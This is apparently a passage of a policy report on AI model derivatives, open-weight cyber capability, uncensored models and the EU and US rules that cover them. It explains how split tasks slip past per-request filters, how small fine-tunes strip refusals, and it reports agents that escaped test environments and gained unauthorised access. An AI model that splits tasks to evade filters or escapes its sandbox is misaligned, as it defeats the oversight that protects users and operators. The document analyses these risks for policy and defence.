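Brown and colleagues measured how well filters recognise the pieces of a split task. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a filter ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.50. A standard filter that checked one request at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. Training it on examples of split tasks raised its score on the pieces to 0.76.

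Looking at a user's history works better. When a larger model reviewed each user's most suspicious requests together, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker who expects this review can still force it to raise many false alarms. The method also depends on the provider being able to trace all the requests to one person, which is difficult if that person spreads them across accounts or companies.

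The three US agencies allege that the Chinese companies did this, spreading their requests across providers so that no single provider would notice. They recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers share information to find such campaigns. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it already shares some intelligence with authorities and industry partners.

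Sharing should help most against very large campaigns, because their volume makes them easier to detect. In the Llama experiment, Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 5,000 answers in most runs, compared with the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's cases, so an alarm set for volumes that large would probably miss a small group copying the experiment. They suggest that providers could vet customers before giving them advanced scientific help, which would let a provider act without recognising harm in each request.

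### Choosing which combinations to test

Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations throughout a model's life, since any new release may be dangerous in combination with an existing model. But 20 models make 190 pairs, so developers have to choose which ones to test.

A developer can learn much about task splitting by testing its own model with the safeguards off. The pair depends on the strong model for the hard parts, so that model's full ability gives a rough ceiling on what it can contribute. Brown and colleagues' pair stayed well below such a ceiling, since GPT-5 and its partner missed about half of a set of questions that strong models without refusals could answer. Task splitting is a bigger problem for compliance tests, because GPT-5's refusals alone would have suggested almost complete protection on these questions.

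The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of partner. A useful task is one that the weak model cannot do and the strong model could do but refuses to. Such tasks are rare. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading test of hazardous knowledge without refusing, so that test can't be used to measure what their refusals prevent. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidates to get their 50 biology questions.

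Complementary skill requires a different partner, because the pair can exceed what either model achieves alone at full ability. The most useful partner may be weaker overall, as V4 Pro was, provided it solves different tasks. Evaluators could make such partners easy to find by publishing which tasks each model solved, not just the total. Anyone could then calculate which tasks a pair would cover and run new tests only on the promising pairs. The comparison should give the best single model the same total budget as the pair, in both tokens and money.

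A developer of open-weight models can check the distillation route before release by fine-tuning its model on harmless answers from the strongest models available, then testing for dangerous ability. Kaunismaa and colleagues add that the developer should also allow for stronger models released later. The developer of the strong model, in turn, has to guess which open-weight models people will train on its answers. A government institute may be better placed than either company to test the two models together. UK AISI already evaluates models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could add open-weight models that neither company would think to include.

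## How far derivatives have spread and what harm has been seen

The danger from a derivative, or from an agent that someone builds at home, depends partly on the model it is built on. Developers have so far kept the weights of the most capable models private, so anyone who alters weights starts from a weaker model. In cybersecurity, models with public weights are now several months behind the most capable ones.

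### The lag behind closed models

UK AISI published its first estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). UK AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, found the closed models with similar scores, and counted the months between the release dates.

Each model made five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. The models also attacked simulated networks, including a company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attacked the company network ten times, with up to 100 million tokens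 per run. CAISI made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2.

| Open-weight model | Evaluator and test | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
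| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Overall, UK AISI puts V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range understates V4 Pro's lag on the company network, where it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was itself behind the frontier.

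The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how well the models would perform against a well-defended company. On the other hand, the evaluators did not tune their set-up for the open-weight models, which probably lowered the scores slightly.

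A lag in months doesn't show how far apart two models are in ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only two months before GLM-5.2 came out, but Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available flags in CAISI's run of ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump that large. GLM-5.3 later came close to repeating it, at least on Anthropic's exploit tests.

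The lag also depends on the skill tested, and an attacker can pick the tasks a model does best. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 further back, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities on CyberGym but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

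Governments can sometimes measure a model before its weights are public. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included ExploitBench, came out on 23 July. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, had announced that it would release the weights at the end of that month.

Price may matter as much as the lag. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though V4 Pro would usually get less far. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

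### Counting uncensored models

Hugging Face, a website where people share models, held about three million of them in July 2026, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that more than 6,500 carried labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" that month, meaning someone had removed the model's refusals. That was about 0.2% of the models on the site.

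Labels give only a rough count. The same altered model may appear several times in different file formats, which inflates the total. But the count misses models that lost their refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning, because someone who trained a model on harmless data would have no reason to label it uncensored.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do some of these things, but its maker may not have designed it for them. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 without safeguards to users who accepted certain conditions. This model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Another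 uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still available. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

When a host removes models, users can take them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the sharing site Civitai banned image models that reproduce real people's likenesses, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. People had used such models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. This harm is easier to document than a cyberattack because the victim appears in the output. The problem continued into 2026. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine leading image tools on the site and found seven that would undress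 a woman in response to a plain prompt.

Download counts are a poor measure of such harm. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face to test it, and a criminal's download would be counted the same way. One download can also supply any number of private copies. An attacker may not need to download anything, because companies host open-weight models and sell access to them.

People disagree about who wants uncensored models. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that the models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he also calls the collection a natural magnet for criminals. He points out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. Hosting the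 models therefore adds access for people who could not or would not do so.

### Tracing a model's descendants

Uploaders can name the model that a derivative came from, and researchers can combine these links into a family tree. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used this approach to find uncensored models on sites such as Hugging Face. It mapped which models came from others through fine-tuning, merging or compression, and which datasets connected them. It cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models.

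If an uploader hides a model's origin, an investigator can compare its weights with those of the suspected original, since fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly. Merging complicates the comparison because the new model was built from several others. The comparison does not work for distillation, since the two models need not share any weights, so the investigator has to look for similarities in their answers. The investigator also cannot compare weights when a company keeps its derivative private and sells only a finished product.

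In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported the results of a seven-month investigation into such products. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees contrast this with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove and replace. That process was slow, but officials could locate the equipment.

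The committees are mainly concerned about dependence on China, and a business using a Chinese model to answer customers' questions isn't one of the harms that frontier evaluations test for. Their finding still bears on safety because a developer who discovers a flaw in the original model cannot warn everyone affected if nobody knows which products contain a derivative.

### The case that the danger is overstated

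Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, set out the sceptical case in his 6 October 2026 post "The cyber risk discourse is broken". When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, prominent commentators predicted disaster if criminals or hostile states obtained it. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had since reached the same level of ability. More than a month after the release of its weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

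He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He thought security incidents would have increased, but that this would have sped up an existing trend rather than been a sudden change. He also argued that the people warning about open-weight models had made a testable prediction, and that it was on course to prove wrong.

A capable model might not quickly lead to attacks, for several reasons. According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert had earlier argued that weights are of little use without the computing power and tools to run them effectively. CAISI needed data-centre chips to test GLM-5.2, although an attacker can rent these or pay a company that already hosts the model. An exploit is also only one step in an attack. An attacker with a browser exploit, for example, must still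 get victims to visit a malicious website. Ordinary security can stop an attack at other steps, and the experts cited in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think established controls can largely contain the threat.

Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after weeks in which researchers disclosed many critical software vulnerabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought the word "fine" understated the cost and disruption of the changes the software industry would have to make.

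### The South Korean bank attacks

The main public evidence against Lambert's first post appeared the next day, 7 October, when the American security firm CrowdStrike published its findings on the tools used to breach several South Korean banks. The breaches had come to light on 30 September. Lee (2026) describes the findings in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed program that carries out penetration tests by itself; two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3; xAI's Grok 4.6; and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

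By 14 October, South Korea's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The breaches were the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector, according to Smalley (2026) in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, in 11 days (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). The timing suggests the breaches damaged confidence, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall they caused.

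The attacks caused real harm and involved open-weight models, so they seem to weaken Lambert's claim that little had changed. They fit his prediction of an acceleration better than predictions of disaster, since the banks kept operating. The regulator also found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it reviewed, which supports the view that ordinary precautions still matter.

The case provides little evidence about derivatives in particular. CrowdStrike named the original models, and nothing in its reported findings suggests that the attacker altered their weights. The danger came from combining several models with scaffolds that let them act. Because the attacker used both open-weight models and closed products, it is unclear whether the attacks would have failed without the open-weight models.

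### Unattributed and delayed attacks

A lack of reported attacks is good evidence of safety only if investigators would probably have noticed any attacks and traced them to the model. Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that GLM-5.3 would enable serious attacks. If investigators would have traced such attacks to the model within six weeks 90% of the time, six weeks without a report should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they would have done so only 20% of the time, it should fall only to about 44%.

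The true figure is probably closer to the lower one, because no developer keeps records of what a model does on a private machine. In South Korea, CrowdStrike described the contents of one of the attacker's Claude Code sessions, but a more careful attacker might leave no evidence of which model they used. A week after the breaches came to light, the experts cited in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) still did not know who was responsible.

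Later incidents are also hard to link to open-weight models. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list a series of breaches and failures in the weeks before 30 November, including a loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Criminals stole from such exchanges long before they had capable AI, so these losses aren't evidence for or against open-weight models until someone establishes which tools the attackers used.

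Attacks may also come late because they take preparation. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to exploit the "patch gap", the time after a developer publishes a security fix, which reveals the flaw, and before the fix reaches users' computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer.

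The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. Once the environment was ready, each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A criminal group might need weeks to prepare and then be able to attack cheaply and often. The results also partly support sceptics, because similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after the team had spent about another $100,000.

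### Marginal risk and the value to defenders

How much an open-weight model adds to the danger depends on who uses it. mtslive's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that Mythos's advantage over the weaker GLM-5.2 is large for an amateur but much smaller for a state with hundreds of offensive cyber experts. By that reasoning, amateurs gained most when GLM-5.3 made abilities similar to Mythos's freely available. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe expects states to train open-weight models further for their own operations, which may be another way they gain.

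An uncensored derivative adds little if the original model already complies. Ament and colleagues presented their browser attacks as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company hosting GLM-5.3. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests that were openly malicious but none of ten exploit-building tasks. The model was more cautious than other Chinese models about sensitive biological questions, so removing its refusals could make more difference on those questions.

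Defenders use the same models. They can run open-weight models on their own machines without sending confidential data to a developer, and no developer can change or withdraw their copy. SC Media reports that Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old. Epoch AI's researchers told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that GLM-5.3 had used in its attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

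Saxe thinks AI has favoured defenders so far. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that policy should move beyond trying to deny attackers access to frontier models. Uren thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have already accepted that they cannot confine these models' abilities to well-meaning users (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026).

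Finding flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them before attackers use them. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall, but they recommend delivering fixes faster and keeping them private until they are ready to install. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 built an attack in less than two days.

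## Where AI rules draw the line around a model

Laws on frontier AI mostly apply to single models, so lawmakers have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one and who must then test it. The European Union has the most detailed answer. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but doesn't specify when someone who changes another company's model takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test for this.

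### The one-third rule

A general-purpose model can competently do many different tasks. As a rough guide, the Commission includes models that generate language, images or video and were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The provider is the person or company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also keep technical documentation.

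The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models, including those that publish the weights, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

Someone who alters another company's model is a downstream modifier. The European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as the provider of the altered model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one-third as much compute as training the original model.

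Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't reasonably estimate it, they use a fallback value, which is one-third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier who becomes a provider must document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary need cover only the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the European Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission mentions only the lighter duties in its public summary of the guidelines. The original provider keeps its own obligations, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead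 of 2 August deadline* points out.

It is unclear how firm the one-third line is. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), regulators are to judge case by case whether a change is significant. On that reading, a small fine-tune that removed a dangerous model's refusals could count as significant, because it changes the systemic risk. In the Commission's summary, however, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" above one-third. A company below the line can therefore reasonably expect the Commission to leave it alone, although the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

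### A worked example

Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model. The threshold for a modifier is one-third of that, or 10^25 FLOP.

Another company then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens. The model has 70 billion active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for each token. The guidelines approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

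6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

The fine-tune would fall short of the threshold by a factor of over two million. The company would need to train on about 24 trillion tokens to reach it. The guidelines' annex lists several small models whose entire training used between 10 and 36 trillion tokens. The fallback value is lower in this case, but the fine-tune would still fall short of it by a factor of nearly 800,000.

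The one-third sign therefore covers retraining on the scale of pre-training, but almost nothing that people normally call fine-tuning. It also misses changes that matter for safety. Fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples removed most of Llama 3.1 405B's refusals. If those examples averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them took less than 10^17 FLOP, while Meta put the model's training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

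A well-funded attacker comes much closer to the threshold. OpenAI has reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so an attacker would become a provider at one-third of that, or 700,000 hours. The minimum budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker, $1 million, buys 500,000 hours at $2 an hour, about 70% of the threshold. Even past the threshold, the rule would do little to stop someone who alters a model privately to commit a crime, because that person neither puts it on the market nor notifies the Commission.

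### The Commission's reasons for a high threshold

The Commission starts from ordinary product law, under which only an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type creates a new product. It wants most companies to be able to adapt models without taking on a developer's paperwork. The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet the threshold, but it calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and expects the number to rise as modifiers use more compute.

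The Commission expects a model modified beyond the one-third threshold to present significantly different systemic risk, which the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This is its reason for giving the modifier a separate duty to assess that risk.

The argument works fairly well for capability, which tends to rise with compute, but badly for compliance and emergent misalignment, which small amounts of training can change greatly. It also implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and anyone who publishes weights in 2026 knows that users can remove the model's refusals. Europe's protection against small fine-tunes therefore depends mainly on the original provider's obligations. The two-million-fold gap in the example does not by itself mean that nobody is responsible.

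### Duties that stay with the original provider

The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to its own model, from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, as part of one model's lifecycle, so later post-training by the same provider does not create a new model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base, would count as one model despite the large difference in their hacking ability. A provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the lifecycle, so regulators need not rely on an outdated test.

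The original provider's duties may also cover fine-tuning services. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. A developer that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own servers and keeps the weights might therefore count as the modifier, even though the customer supplied the data.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, spells out these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. A provider that doesn't sign must show its compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's.

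The Code requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, so that they don't underestimate it. These methods include fine-tuning, better scaffolds, more tools and more computing power during the test. Where misuse is a concern, the evaluators' effort must match what a realistic attacker could manage. Evaluators must also use scaffolds and tools equivalent to those expected in the model's actual use. Expected use includes the products the provider is planning. It also includes the ways people already use similar models, if the provider knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model.

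The Code's rules on safeguards and safety margins account for foreseeable modification. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider releases the model. Providers must also leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after the assessment or the tests understated them. If further post-training, new tools or larger compute budgets materially change what the model can do, providers must update the report they gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

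In principle, the Code addresses many of the problems with pre-release tests. A provider that followed it fully would test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, use a good scaffold, and allow for later improvement. The requirement on safeguards is harder to satisfy for open-weight models, because the provider would have to show that the model is acceptably safe even without its refusals. The duty to update also has less effect on these models, because the provider can't see how people change their own copies.

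### Agents between model duties and system duties

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. The strictest of these rules mostly depend on what the system is for. A system for recruitment or credit scoring is high-risk, but a general coding agent is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. A penetration-testing program like ARTEX, which the South Korean banks' attacker used, does not fit any of the Act's listed purposes either.

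A small company that connects a frontier model to a command line, a browser and a customer's database uses no training compute, so it falls far below the one-third compute threshold. The European Commission treats the company as the provider of a system, subject to any duties that apply to that system, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model. If the product has no high-risk purpose, the company does not have to test whether its scaffold has made the model better at hacking.

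The developer's duties continue when its model becomes part of someone else's product, and under the Code it should have tested the kinds of scaffold it could expect. This requirement covers an ordinary coding agent reasonably well, but a new scaffold that works much better than earlier ones may go untested until the developer learns of it.

Supervision divides along the same line. The AI Office oversees an AI system when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If another company builds an otherwise identical agent on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model, but national authorities generally supervise the agent.

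### Distilled and merged models in the compute count

The guidelines' annex sets out which compute counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. A company that distils a stronger model has to count the compute used to generate that model's answers, unless the answers are publicly available, but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

Generating answers is cheap by comparison. Take the 16 million exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's February accusation, and assume that each answer had 1,000 tokens and that the model used 100 billion active parameters. Generation takes about two FLOP per parameter per token:

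2 × 10^11 × (1.6 × 10^10) = 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 0.03% of the threshold. A distilled model can therefore gain abilities from a model that took far more compute to train, while its own compute total hardly changes.

A company that merges two models by combining their weights must count the compute that went into both. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the law presumes it poses systemic risk, whether or not merging made it more capable. It is less clear that the company becomes the merged model's provider, since merging uses almost no training compute. Two models that only exchange messages count as separate models, so their compute is not added together, but the Code lists access to other AI models among the things a provider should consider when assessing risk.

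### Enforcement and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order changes or a recall. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open-weight model, a recall could stop only further distribution in the EU. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.3, have until August 2027 to comply.

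The first dispute over these powers concerns agents in tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the underlying legal problem as whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing.

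*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. But Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

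The guidelines give the Commission some support. They start a model's lifecycle at pre-training, can require notification before training ends, and treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, including a cyberattack, as a reportable incident. But guidelines can't narrow an exemption that legislators wrote into the Act. The Act denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes by accident fits that definition poorly.

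The lawyers therefore seem to have the better argument for models that were not yet on the market. Their case is weaker for a model already on the market, because its provider has continuing duties and the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. If the exemption does apply, the Act's model rules would not cover agents during some of their riskiest use, when testers have removed the safeguards and given them powerful tools.

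### California's vetoed bill and the law that followed

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later, dealt with derivatives more directly than the laws that followed. It defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also defined a "covered model derivative", which included an unmodified copy, a copy with limited fine-tuning, and a copy combined with other software, which would have included a model in a scaffold.

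SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned a covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, which made the result a new covered model. For an original model at the 10^26 threshold, that is 30% of its training compute, very close to the European threshold. The main difference was that SB 1047 expressly included derivatives below the fine-tuning threshold in the original developer's duty of care.

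The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, including other models, unless the covered model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause that harm. Open-weight developers still objected that they would be held responsible for what others did with their models. Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

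Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the category of derivatives. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer toward it. A person is a "frontier developer" only if they have used, or plan to use, that much computing to train a model. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it on a modest budget therefore has no duties under the law.

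SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they decide that a modification is substantial. The law thus largely lets developers decide which changes to their models count as substantial. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, which goes further than the EU appears to.

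### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

The clause defined distillation narrowly, as training a smaller model to have similar or equivalent abilities to the larger one, so a model that recovered 39% of a gap in chemistry might not have qualified. The duties also applied only to a "large developer", a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small company could have distilled a frontier model for $6 million without taking on any of these duties.

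Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. California's definition has no distillation clause, so adopting it in full would have removed New York's, and it is doubtful that the clause survived. The agreement also placed a new AI oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

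### The White House accord and a secret threshold

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name follows an order of the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The two-page accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). These companies commit to internal controls on capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors.

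The companies also promise to ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. This commitment concerns what a model does, so it plausibly covers the agents and fine-tuned versions the companies run themselves. It creates no duty for a customer who builds an agent or for an outsider who alters Meta's published weights. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements.

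A separate federal programme covers models according to their capability. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to create a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Center for American Progress describes these as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision, and the administration does not plan to publish the resulting voluntary framework.

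A capability threshold could include a distilled model or a powerful derivative that a compute threshold would miss. Secrecy makes it hard to know whether this one does. Outsiders can't tell which scaffold the testers use or whether they test altered weights, and a company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

### What each definition covers

| Rule | A fine-tune by someone else | A scaffold | A distilled model | Several models together |
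|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, guidelines and Code | Modifier becomes provider above about one-third; below it, original provider must consider foreseeable changes | Model provider tests expected scaffolds; builder has system duties, mostly by purpose | Counts its own training and private generated data, not the stronger model's training | Merged weights add up; models that exchange messages stay separate |
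| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes: original developer's duty, then the fine-tuner's from 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Yes, as a copy combined with other software | Only if its own training met the thresholds | Yes, if the covered model materially contributed to the harm |
| SB 53 | Only if the modifier itself used more than 10^26 operations | Only through the original developer's own assessment | Only if its own training exceeded 10^26 operations | No separate provision |
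| RAISE Act | As passed, only for large developers; the rewrite follows SB 53 | No separate provision | Named in the June 2025 bill; survival doubtful | No separate provision |
| White House accord | No, unless a signatory makes it | Plausibly, if a signatory runs it | Only a signatory's own | Plausibly, if a signatory runs them |

GLM-5.3 shows how a compute threshold can miss a model even if nobody alters it. Z.ai said the first GLM-5 had 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. If GLM-5.3's base is similar, its pre-training took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and less than a tenth of California's threshold. Post-training would add to that total, but Z.ai gives no figure for it. The European Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities. SB 53 gives California's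 officials no similar power, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

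## How financial activity moved outside bank regulation

Lawmakers set most of these AI thresholds in the past few years, so there is little evidence yet of how companies respond to them. Bank regulators have used numerical thresholds for decades, and economists have measured how much lending moved to firms outside bank regulation.

### What a bank does and why it needs capital

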